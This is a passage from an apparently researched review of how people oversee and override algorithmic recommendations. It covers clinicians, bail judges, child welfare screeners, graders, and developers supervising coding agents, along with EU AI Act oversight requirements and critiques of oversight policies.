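People with some power to change the forecasts were also more accurate, mainly because they relied on the model more. Those who could adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by only 4.7 on average. A clinic can't let a dermatologist adjust the label "benign" by a small amount, but it could limit the number of overrides. Participants who could replace 10 forecasts replaced 8.5 on average, so such a limit would probably prevent some overrides.

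Later work suggests that the aversion is less specific to algorithms than it first seemed. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman report four experiments in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, one of which repeats an influential earlier study. Mistakes that even a layperson could recognise put people off much more than equally large mistakes that were harder to spot. After a blatant mistake, people avoided another person much as they avoided an algorithm. Medical models sometimes fail on images that look easy, so a dermatologist who sees a model label a tattoo as a melanoma may start to override its correct labels on difficult moles.

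People also tend to assume that algorithms can't learn from mistakes, as Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies. In *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025), 1,167 people made financial or health-related choices and used algorithms more when a label described the algorithm as learning. Such a label doesn't identify which predictions are wrong, so it should help people who override too much and harm people who already accept too much.

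### Discriminatory recommendations in hiring and lending

Review can also fail in both directions at once. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a test by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of whether professionals would correct a discriminatory model. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany did timed arithmetic and played a game in which they chose how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. The researchers used the results to train models that recommended whom to hire or lend to. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" ones did not.

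In the experiment, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They were randomly assigned to work alone, with a fair model or with a generic one. Those with a generic model read a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

Professionals working alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic model, which strongly favoured men, the professionals discriminated against women instead.

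The warning did not make people more careful with the generic model. They followed both models about equally, and neither very closely. Even when the model's overall grades for two applicants differed by two points, people chose the one with the better grade only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion. That is true of how often people complied, but the generic model still reversed the direction of the gender bias. The professionals' resistance presumably reduced the effect of the discrimination and of the useful advice about education and interviews equally. The results also count against the worry that biased people would use a fair model's grades to discriminate more precisely, because people's stated preferences influenced their choices as much with either model as without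 one.

People may follow biased advice more closely when they see no reason not to. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington experiment in which people picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled race. People's choices mirrored the bias in the AI's suggestions. Because those four candidates were equally qualified, following the advice had no obvious downside, whereas the professionals in the European study had many other differences to weigh.

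### Explanations

Designers often add explanations so that reviewers can see why a model made its prediction. In principle, a dermatologist who sees that a model predicted melanoma because of a ruler at the edge of the photograph will override the prediction. Punzi and colleagues write that explanations help people monitor models, but they give no effect sizes.

Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea directly by randomly giving about half of their clinicians explanations, which marked the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with explanations and by 11.3 without them. This difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from a harm of 2.7 points to a benefit of 7.2. The explanations may have helped modestly, but they clearly did not stop biased predictions from lowering accuracy.

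The explanations failed even though they contained the clue the clinicians needed. The University of Michigan notes that some showed the model was relying on low bone density, which has no bearing on these diagnoses. According to Jabbour, a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. Practice may not be enough either. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of experience.

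When models are accurate, explanations have improved people's decisions little beyond what the predictions alone achieve. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without the model, 87.7% when they saw its predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of influential pixels, but the last gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight compared types of explanation by how well people understood, trusted and liked them, none of which necessarily improves decisions.

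Some positive results come from experiments that could hardly have detected harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people accept more of it raises accuracy, including an explanation that would be just as persuasive if the advice were wrong. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explained assessments led people to accept more of both the correct and the incorrect advice.

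The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference between experiments with and without explanations, while the 2026 one found more augmentation where the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). Generative AI may have made explanations more useful, because a reader can learn things from a paragraph that cites a guideline that they can't learn from a heat map.

But the 2026 result is an association across experiments that differ in many other ways. In the same study, crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) benefited less from AI than other participants. Suppose that explanations have no effect, and that *g* is 0.3 in experiments with crowdworkers and 0.7 in all others. If 20% of the experiments with explanations use crowdworkers, compared with 60% of those without, the average *g* will be 0.62 with explanations and 0.46 without. Explanations will appear to help, although the whole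 difference comes from who took part.

Random assignment removes this problem, because the clinicians with and without explanations in Jabbour's study differed only by chance. Vaccaro and colleagues treat their comparisons as descriptive. They analysed each feature separately and did not correct for multiple tests, which makes it more likely that some features looked important by chance. They also measured gains over people working alone, so a larger gain may only mean that people accepted more advice from a good model. Current evidence suggests that explanations give clinics little protection when a model is wrong.

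### Displayed confidence

A calibrated confidence score beside each label could help a reviewer decide which labels to check. A dermatologist who overrides mainly low-scoring labels could catch more errors without overriding many more correct labels.

In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, displaying the model's confidence made no significant difference on average to augmentation or synergy. They suggest that researchers put less effort into confidence displays and explanations and more into studying how to divide tasks between people and AI.

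That may be premature for confidence scores. The comparison has the same weakness as the one for explanations, since it compares different experiments. It also groups all confidence displays together, although well-calibrated scores could help in some experiments and overconfident ones could do harm in others. Even a good score draws attention away from the confident mistakes that only a reviewer could catch.

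### Judging before seeing the prediction

Reviewers who see a model's label before making their own diagnosis may look mainly for signs that support it, a habit known as confirmation bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) mention in *Confirmation bias* that earlier researchers proposed showing the prediction later as one remedy. Reviewers then have their own diagnosis to compare with the label. However, a dermatologist has to make a full diagnosis of every image, and may then stick with it even when the model is right.

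To measure the effect of judging a case before seeing the model's prediction, an experimenter would have to decide at random who judges first. Recchia and colleagues asked all 192 participants in their first study for their own estimates before they talked to the model, so their results can't show what the order contributed. The neurosurgeons also read scans alone before they saw any predictions. In the European hiring study, every professional ranked the importance of gender, nationality and other traits before seeing a recommendation, and the generic model still shifted their choices. This is only slight evidence against having people judge first, because committing to general criteria is weaker than committing to an answer.

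Recchia and colleagues did run a randomised test of a related remedy. Participants answered difficult two-choice questions with help from a 2023 version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, a 2-point drop in accuracy when it was right would cancel a 6-point gain when it was wrong.

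In a second study, participants checked the model's long answers by searching online, and some also received guidance from the model on how to do so. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

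## Overrides in courts and child welfare offices

Researchers who run an experiment usually know the right answer to every case. In courts and child welfare offices, whether anyone learns the right answer often depends on the decision. A court can find out whether a defendant released before trial misses a hearing or gets arrested again, but it can't find out what a detained defendant would have done if released.

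This is the *selective-outcome problem*, also called the selective labels problem. It completely hides the results of one kind of override.

| Algorithm recommends | Judge decides | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Whether release was a mistake |
| Detain | Release (lenient override) | Whether the override was a mistake |
| Release | Detain (harsh override) | Nothing |
| Detain | Detain | Nothing |

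A judge may detain defendants because of something worrying that isn't in the data. If so, assuming that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same risk score makes the algorithm's advice to release them look safer than it was. Making no assumption about their behavior leaves a wide range of possible results. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) calculated that the share of judges in one city who did worse than an algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether none or all of the detained defendants would have got into trouble.

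### Bail judges and an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues used differences between judges to narrow that range. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a hearing and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest score for a new arrest. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The law let judges consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed hearing or a new arrest, so that risk is a reasonable basis for assessing their decisions.

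Judges in this city work in shifts, so defendants are assigned to them almost at random, and different judges see similar defendants on average. Some judges release nearly everyone whose score is below a given cutoff, so the misconduct rate among the people they release is close to the rate for everyone below that cutoff. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for many cutoffs to get the misconduct rate that the algorithm would have had at each release rate.

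They then compared each judge *j* with the algorithm:

$$\Delta M_j = M_j - M_{\text{alg}}(R_j)$$

Here *R_j* is the share of defendants the judge releases, and *M_j* is the misconduct rate among them. *M*_alg(*R_j*) is what the misconduct rate would be if the algorithm released the same share, starting with the defendants with the lowest scores. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because they want to release fewer people has a difference of zero. A positive difference means the judge chose riskier people to release than the algorithm would have.

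Defendants' misconduct rates were on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. An estimated 69% (standard error 14 percentage points) did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random.

The overall rates show how badly the typical judge sorted defendants. The judges released 83% of them, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. The estimated rate for all defendants, including those in jail, is only 14.7%. These figures imply that the detained defendants were less risky than the released ones, with a misconduct rate of roughly 9%, though the margin of error on that estimate is wide. Releasing everyone would still increase total misconduct, from about 13 to 15 cases per 100 defendants, because more people would be free to commit it.

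These results depend on extrapolating beyond what most judges do, but they hold up well with less extrapolation. When the extrapolation went only as far as the most lenient real judge, with best and worst cases used for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Luck can't explain the differences between judges, since those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half (a correlation of 0.64).

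### What distinguishes the better judges

The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify exactly who beats the algorithm, so Angelova and colleagues compared judges who were at least 90% likely to underperform the algorithm with all other judges.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm uses, such as criminal history and current charges. Experience, gender, race, political party and legal training did not predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

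The difference between the judges seems to come from how they used the other information. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although these facts barely predict misconduct. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that does predict misconduct. They set money bail about 10 percentage points more often, even though the report they worked from didn't show what a defendant could afford. The better judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.

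The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. The extra detentions did not detectably lower the misconduct rate among the people released.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and finances, and less on race. The sample is small, and none of these comparisons proves what makes a judge good, but they fit the idea that people can improve on a model when they have information the model lacks. Most judges did worse with the same extra information because they gave weight to the wrong parts of it.

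### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

All the judges in that city saw the algorithm's recommendations, so the study can't show whether the recommendations helped them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge either requires cash bail or releases the defendant on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. In randomly selected cases, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses the defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history.

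Random assignment gets around the missing outcomes in a neat way. Suppose that for every 1,000 defendants, the judge correctly gives a signature bond to 560 with recommendations and to 540 without them. Both groups contain the same number of people who would stay out of trouble, on average, whatever that number is. So if the judge correctly releases 20 more of them, the judge must also be imposing needless cash bail on 20 fewer. In symbols, with TN for correct releases and FP for needless cash bail,

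$$\text{FP}_{\text{with}} - \text{FP}_{\text{without}} = -(\text{TN}_{\text{with}} - \text{TN}_{\text{without}})$$

The other kind of error, a release followed by a new arrest, appears in the records. The researchers can therefore measure how recommendations change the total number of errors without knowing the total.

In 1,891 first-arrest cases, the judge agreed with the tool about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but the error rate did not change significantly. Even the best rule the researchers found for when to show recommendations would have reduced the error rate by only about 1 point.

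The researchers also compared the judge with the tool deciding alone. The tool never decided bail alone, so they could only calculate a range for the difference, using the best and worst cases for the missing outcomes. The tool would have imposed needless cash bail clearly more often than the judge, but there was no clear difference in how often each would have released someone who was then arrested again. The judge was therefore clearly better only if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new arrest. Below that ratio, it is unclear which was better. Llama 3, an older language model, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the same facts.

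These interim results cover about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method.

### Why both results can be true

One study finds that an algorithm beats most judges, and the other finds that a judge beats an algorithm, at least at avoiding needless cash bail. But the studies differ in almost every respect, including the number of judges. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that an earlier analysis of the Wisconsin trial evaluated only one judge.

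| | Angelova and colleagues | Ben-Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Large mid-Atlantic city | Dane County, Wisconsin |
| Cases | 37,855 | 1,891 |
| Judges | 62 | Apparently one |
| Algorithm | Local risk tool | Public Safety Assessment |
| Decision | Release or detain | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Main outcome | Missed hearing or new arrest | New arrest |
| Comparison | Algorithm at the judge's own release rate | Judge without recommendations; algorithm at its own cutoff |

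If 10% of judges can outperform an algorithm, the judge in a single-judge trial may be one of them. The tools also differ, so a judge who does worse than one might do better than the other.

The last row of the table matters most. In the mid-Atlantic study, the algorithm had to release as many people as the judge did, so the comparison measured only who ranked defendants better by risk. In Wisconsin, the tool used its own cutoff, which was harsher than the judge's. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge and still make more errors if its cutoff is badly chosen. The invented figures below show this for 1,000 defendants, of whom 250 would be rearrested if released.

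| | Cash bail | Needless cash bail | Released, then arrested | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 200 | 140 | 190 | 330 |
| Tool, at the judge's rate | 200 | 120 | 170 | 290 |
| Tool, at its own cutoff | 400 | 270 | 120 | 390 |

The first study would conclude from these figures that the tool beats the judge, and the second that the judge beats the tool. Nobody knows whether this happened in Dane County, because the trial did not compare the judge with the tool at the same rate of cash bail. But the possibility means that a court deciding whether to restrict overrides has to consider both how well an algorithm ranks people and where the cutoff is.

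The finding that recommendations did not help is even easier to reconcile with the mid-Atlantic results. Recommendations that change few decisions leave judges about as accurate as before, whether they were more or less accurate than the algorithm.

### Recommendations and blame in Kentucky

A recommendation can also change decisions without giving the judge new information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a change in Kentucky law to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. Judges in Kentucky could already learn whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, but the method of calculating risk stayed the same. The selective-outcome problem does not arise because Albright studied what judges decided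 rather than what defendants did afterwards.

The risk score ran from 0 to 24, and defendants who scored 14 or more counted as high risk. After the law, judges gave lenient bail (no money required) about 12.7 percentage points more often to defendants just below that cutoff than to those just above it. Before the law, the gap was already about 6.5 percentage points, partly because one group was labeled "moderate" and the other "high". The recommendation therefore added about 6.2 percentage points.

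Some judges may not have looked at the risk levels until the law required it, which would inflate this estimate. Albright estimates that judges had used the levels in about 80% of cases before the law. Adjusting for the remaining cases gives an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Without a recommendation, 16% of defendants at the cutoff received lenient bail, so the effect is a 30% to 40% increase for this group.

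The recommendation also affected decisions in cases where judges could see without an algorithm that the defendant was low risk. Among people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 66%.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the judge's liability. When a released defendant commits a crime, the public may blame the judge. If the law recommended release, the judge can share that blame with the people who wrote the law. This matches McLaughlin and Spiess's theory that recommendations act as defaults. However, Albright infers the role of liability from the pattern of decisions and does not measure it. Judges may also have complied because they respected the legislature's wishes, or because an override now required them to state a reason, though this took little effort because the reason could be as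 short as "flight risk".

Whichever explanation is right, agreement with an algorithm is weak evidence that people find its predictions convincing. The study also doesn't show whether the more lenient decisions were better. Before the law, 32% of defendants received lenient bail, while the new recommendation covered 90% of defendants. The cutoff was a policy decision to release more people without money bail, and the same risk scores could have supported a much stricter cutoff.

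### Wrong scores at a child maltreatment hotline

Child welfare offices have a similar problem with missing outcomes. If workers don't investigate a report of abuse or neglect, the office may never learn whether the child was in danger. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a risk tool scores each report from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. A technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong, which let De-Arteaga and colleagues study how workers respond to errors. They didn't need to know the outcomes because they compared the workers' decisions with the scores the tool should have shown.

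The study covered 11,802 reports from before and after the county introduced the tool. The tool put a "mandatory" flag on reports with the highest scores for the risk that a child would later be removed from home, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Workers overrode 34% of all these flags and 43% of the mistaken ones. This shows some skill at recognising errors, but they still investigated 57% of the reports flagged by mistake.

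Workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. When a report should have had a mandatory flag, they were about as likely to investigate it even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

The investigations supported these choices. Among investigated reports in the 11 to 15 range, more than half of those whose scores were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. These figures cover only investigated families, so they leave out any children whom workers wrongly passed over.

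Some features of this case made the errors unusually easy to catch. The fault often replaced facts about a family's history with zeros, but workers could still see the correct records in another system and knew what the caller had said. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and newer workers who have always had a score might check the records less carefully. Many of the errors were small. A "wrong" score here means one that differs from what the tool would normally have shown, so the study doesn't show whether workers notice when a correctly calculated score is a poor guide to a child's safety.

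### A trial that followed children into hospital

Grimon and Mills later studied a similar tool in a randomised trial of 4,681 children in a large Colorado county, from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. To measure what happened to the children, Grimon and Mills linked them to statewide hospital records. Hospitals treat injured children whether or not anyone has investigated their families, so these records largely avoid the selective-outcome problem.

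Children whose scores were available to the teams had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (*p* = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). All six kinds of visit became less frequent, but none of the changes was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the way they combined them. They detected no change in how often people reported the children again or how often the county removed them from home. This is encouraging evidence that the tool protected children, but the study needs to be repeated.

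The teams did not achieve this by following the scores. They investigated about the same share of reports with the tool as without it, and either way they were hardly more likely to investigate high-scoring children than low-scoring ones. In Allegheny County, where high scores triggered a mandatory flag, investigations shifted towards high-scoring families after the county introduced its tool. The Colorado teams had no such flag and were trained not to decide on the score alone.

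Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what was happening now. Meeting notes support this. Teams with the tool seemed to pay more attention to family structure and to recent changes in a family's circumstances, and the benefits were greatest in complicated cases. The score did not use the current allegation, so the teams always had important information that the tool lacked. The Wisconsin judge also had information the tool lacked, but a short criminal history is much easier to take in without help than years of child welfare records.

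The tool may also have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black families. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk scores than other children with similar scores, but the two rates were about the same when teams had the tool. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, however, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. They could not test this directly because the law requires some allegations to be investigated whatever the score. The estimate therefore depends on assumptions about investigations that never took place.

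## How reviewers work in practice

Court and hotline records show what people decided, but not whether they understood the model's prediction, had time to check it or felt free to disagree. To learn that, researchers have to watch reviewers at work or ask them. The studies below are small and none measures how accurate the reviewers were, but they help explain why people in one office use a tool while those in another ignore a similar one.

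### Three departments in one hospital

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital. Starting in January 2019, they watched the radiologists work for more than 500 hours over ten months and held 33 interviews. One department looked for lung cancer on CT scans, another looked for breast cancer on mammograms, and the third estimated children's "bone age", a measure of how mature the skeleton is, from an X-ray of the hand. In all three, the radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI tool's result. The tools gave no reasons for their results, which differed from the radiologists' opinions in most cases.

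Only the lung radiologists regularly changed their minds. When the tool marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, adjusted the contrast and compared older scans. One of them rejected one of three unexpected marks and accepted the other two.

The breast radiologists each saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case. They usually glanced at the tool's marks and dismissed them. The bone age radiologists found their task easier but had little to check the tool against. The tool gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", while they matched the X-ray to a textbook with one picture for each year of age. When they disagreed with the tool, they could only look at the same X-ray and textbook again, and they rarely changed their answer.

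Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three things matter: how much time people have, whether the tool makes them more certain, and how much other evidence they can examine. The three departments they studied are too few to separate these factors. But the findings from the bone age department suggest that extra time doesn't help much if there is no other evidence to examine.

At the hospital, people made their own judgment before seeing the tool's, an order some researchers recommend to counter confirmation bias. In two departments, they seem to have relied on the tools too little, but the researchers lacked the long-term patient outcomes needed to confirm this. Ignoring the tools may do more harm today than it did in 2019, since Knowable Magazine reports that AI in radiology now matches or exceeds physicians' performance.

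### What reviewers know about the model

Reviewers often know a lot about the case but little about the model. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues visited the Allegheny County hotline about five years after it began using risk scores. They spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors.

The workers used facts the tool didn't have. In one case the score seemed high because the records included the child's father, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, separated parents had repeatedly reported each other, which raised the score even though the reports weren't evidence of danger. Such knowledge probably helped workers at the same hotline catch some of the wrong scores that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied.

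The county had deliberately told workers little about how the tool worked, because its designers feared that people would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. So the workers experimented by betting on what a score would be, or by running the tool again without one family member to see what changed. Many of their guesses about the tool were right, but some were wrong. For example, several believed that adding people to a report raised the score, when a larger number of children lowers it. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs.

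Wrong guesses about the score can lead to wrong decisions. Since 2018 the score has taken account of the broad type of allegation, but some workers thought that this had little or no effect. A worker who believes this may adjust for the allegation when the score already includes it, which is the double counting that Amin and colleagues model. Secrecy also did not fully prevent what the designers feared, since one worker admitted to holding back when entering allegations that might raise the score unfairly.

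Some reviewers are also unsure what their job is. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops with 12 people who had experience of grading students in computer science or psychology. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most started to grade every answer themselves and then compared their marks with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One said the answers were laid out so much like an exam that they fell back on old habits.

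Later, the participants designed their own grading screens. Two of the four groups left out the choice to accept or override each mark and included only a button to finish the task. This could save a lot of time, but it makes it easy to finish without checking anything. None of the participants had meaningful experience of grading with AI, and the short time limit may account for some of the frustration.

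### Rules for when to check

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers about how they decide what to check when they can't check everything. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. The developers used AI agents that plan and carry out whole programming tasks, so they had the agents' actions to oversee as well as the finished code. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

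The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They did more beforehand, when they listed things the agent must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and split the job into small pieces. Afterwards they reviewed the code, often using one of four shortcuts. The table adds an obvious way each shortcut can fail.

| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Check the agent's plan instead of its code | The agent departs from the plan |
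| Accept code that passes its tests | The tests miss the same problem as the code, especially if the agent wrote both |
| Skim the code, summaries and explanations | Small errors go unnoticed |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar ground | The developer is unlikely to recognise an error |

The last shortcut worries us most because developers who take it check the code least where their own knowledge protects them least. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They read every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another developer gave two agents the same task and trusted the answer more when the agents agreed. That is reasonable only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

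Some developers checked code more carefully when more was at stake. One read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. The graders similarly wanted to check answers with no marks or full marks, unusual answers, and cases where an error would make a student fail. But some also proposed starting with whatever was easiest or most fun to check.

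A rule for choosing which cases to check beats checking at random only if it picks out cases where errors are likely or serious. One grader wanted to start with the marks the AI was least confident about, "where they need me most". If the confidence scores are well calibrated, this rule is better than most of the others.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. The developers they interviewed mostly gave agents small tasks, which made the results easier to review. For longer tasks, the same shortcuts would leave much more unchecked.

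### The cost of disagreeing

In Allegheny County, a supervisor who wants to override a mandatory flag has to write down the reason. Workers had heard about or attended monthly meetings where an analytics team discussed how often they overrode these flags. They didn't know of any fixed limit on overrides, but felt they had exceeded one in some months. Some told Kawakami and colleagues that they sometimes followed the score against their own judgment.

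Allegheny County DHS (2024), the department that runs the hotline, states that screeners "always maintain the discretion" to weigh the score alongside everything else. Both accounts can be true, because people may be allowed to disagree with the score and still expect trouble if they do it often. Albright could only infer from Kentucky's bail decisions that blame affects how people use recommendations. The hotline workers describe such pressure directly, although accounts from 13 people can't show how many decisions it changed.

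The override form was also supposed to collect feedback on the tool. Workers who gave feedback often heard nothing or were told why the score was right, and some gave up. Workers also faced pressure from caseworkers, who complained to one supervisor about having to investigate families whom the supervisor had referred only because of a high score.

Developers who disagree with a coding agent mainly lose time. If a developer asks the agent to fix one error, it may change other parts of the code, and the developer then has to review everything again. Developers are therefore tempted to accept code that is nearly right. The breast radiologists had the opposite problem, because taking the tool's opinion seriously took extra time. A shortage of time can therefore lead to over-reliance in one workplace and under-reliance in another. It may lead people to keep the answer they already have, which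 is the agent's code for developers and their own diagnosis for radiologists.

The bone age department's experience is harder to explain this way. The tool filled its estimate into the report automatically, yet the radiologists rarely kept it. People may be less willing to give up an answer they worked out themselves than one already on the form.

Reviewing can also be emotionally hard. One grader in the workshops looked for answers with too many points but felt bad about lowering the marks, because the students would have kept those points if nobody had intervened. This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's theory that people measure losses relative to the recommended action. Reviewers may therefore leave errors in a student's favour uncorrected more often than errors against the student.

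### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the system, overseers must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when something goes wrong
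- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override its output, or decide not to use it at all
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

The American workplaces described above fall outside the Act, but they show how hard it may be to comply in substance. The hotline workers could formally override their tool, but they didn't know enough about it to say when it was likely to be wrong. The breast radiologists were free to disregard their tool but had less than three minutes to decide whether to do so. Neither article sets a minimum time per case. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect tension between the legal duty and the shortcuts that developers use to work quickly.

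The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. An amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in eight listed areas, including employment and education, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). The regulation did not change the duties on human oversight. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, which would normally include a skin-lesion classifier sold as a medical device, the date is now 2 August 2028. Other parts of the Act already apply, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment mainly bought time.

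### Can oversight rules do harm?

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. These policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and Green found little evidence that they can. If they can't, adding a reviewer makes the algorithm look safe without removing its flaws. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Green as writing that these policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms". The agency can then avoid responsibility for the harm, and the blame may fall on a reviewer who had little chance of preventing it.

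Wilson and colleagues also describe a legal incentive. Some protections in the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so an organisation could benefit from adding a reviewer who changes nothing. The UK's data protection authority insists that human input be meaningful, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it is.

The main reply is that oversight often fails because nobody has designed it properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by researchers from several disciplines, accepts that poor oversight can create an illusion of control, but argues that organisations should choose and train overseers for the role and give them usable information, enough time and the authority to act. It also recommends that other people monitor the whole system, because a reviewer who sees one case at a time may miss a pattern across thousands.

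Sterz and colleagues, whose work Faas and colleagues summarise, name four conditions that an effective overseer must meet. Each seems to have been only weakly met in at least one of the workplaces or workshops above.

| Condition | Meaning | Where it seemed weak |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change the outcome | Hotline workers could override flags but felt pressure not to |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough to spot a problem | Bone age radiologists couldn't tell how the tool reached its estimate |
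| Self-control | The person is fit to act, for example not exhausted | Breast radiologists saw over 100 patients a day |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to do the job properly | Some graders felt bored or useless |

We find Green's point about evidence persuasive, but the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad. The hotline workers caught some wrong scores, and the Colorado trial suggests that teams can use a risk score well if they don't have to follow it. Even if oversight sometimes works, Green's objection holds whenever a regulator accepts the mere presence of a reviewer as proof of safety.

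The reply also does not show that careful design is enough. *Keeping an Eye on AI* turns its framework into a template and applies it to four uses of AI, including hiring and automated insulin delivery. In the hiring example, the template showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. That is useful to know before a system goes live, but the paper does not measure whether the template reduces errors or harm.

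Green proposes making agencies show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. This is compatible with designing oversight well, and it would test the design. An agency could mix cases with known errors into reviewers' normal work and count how many right and wrong predictions they override. Paperwork alone would not be enough, because workers in Allegheny County still described following scores they thought were wrong, even though they could override them and record their reasons on a form, and a team monitored the overall pattern.

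## Models that withhold uncertain predictions

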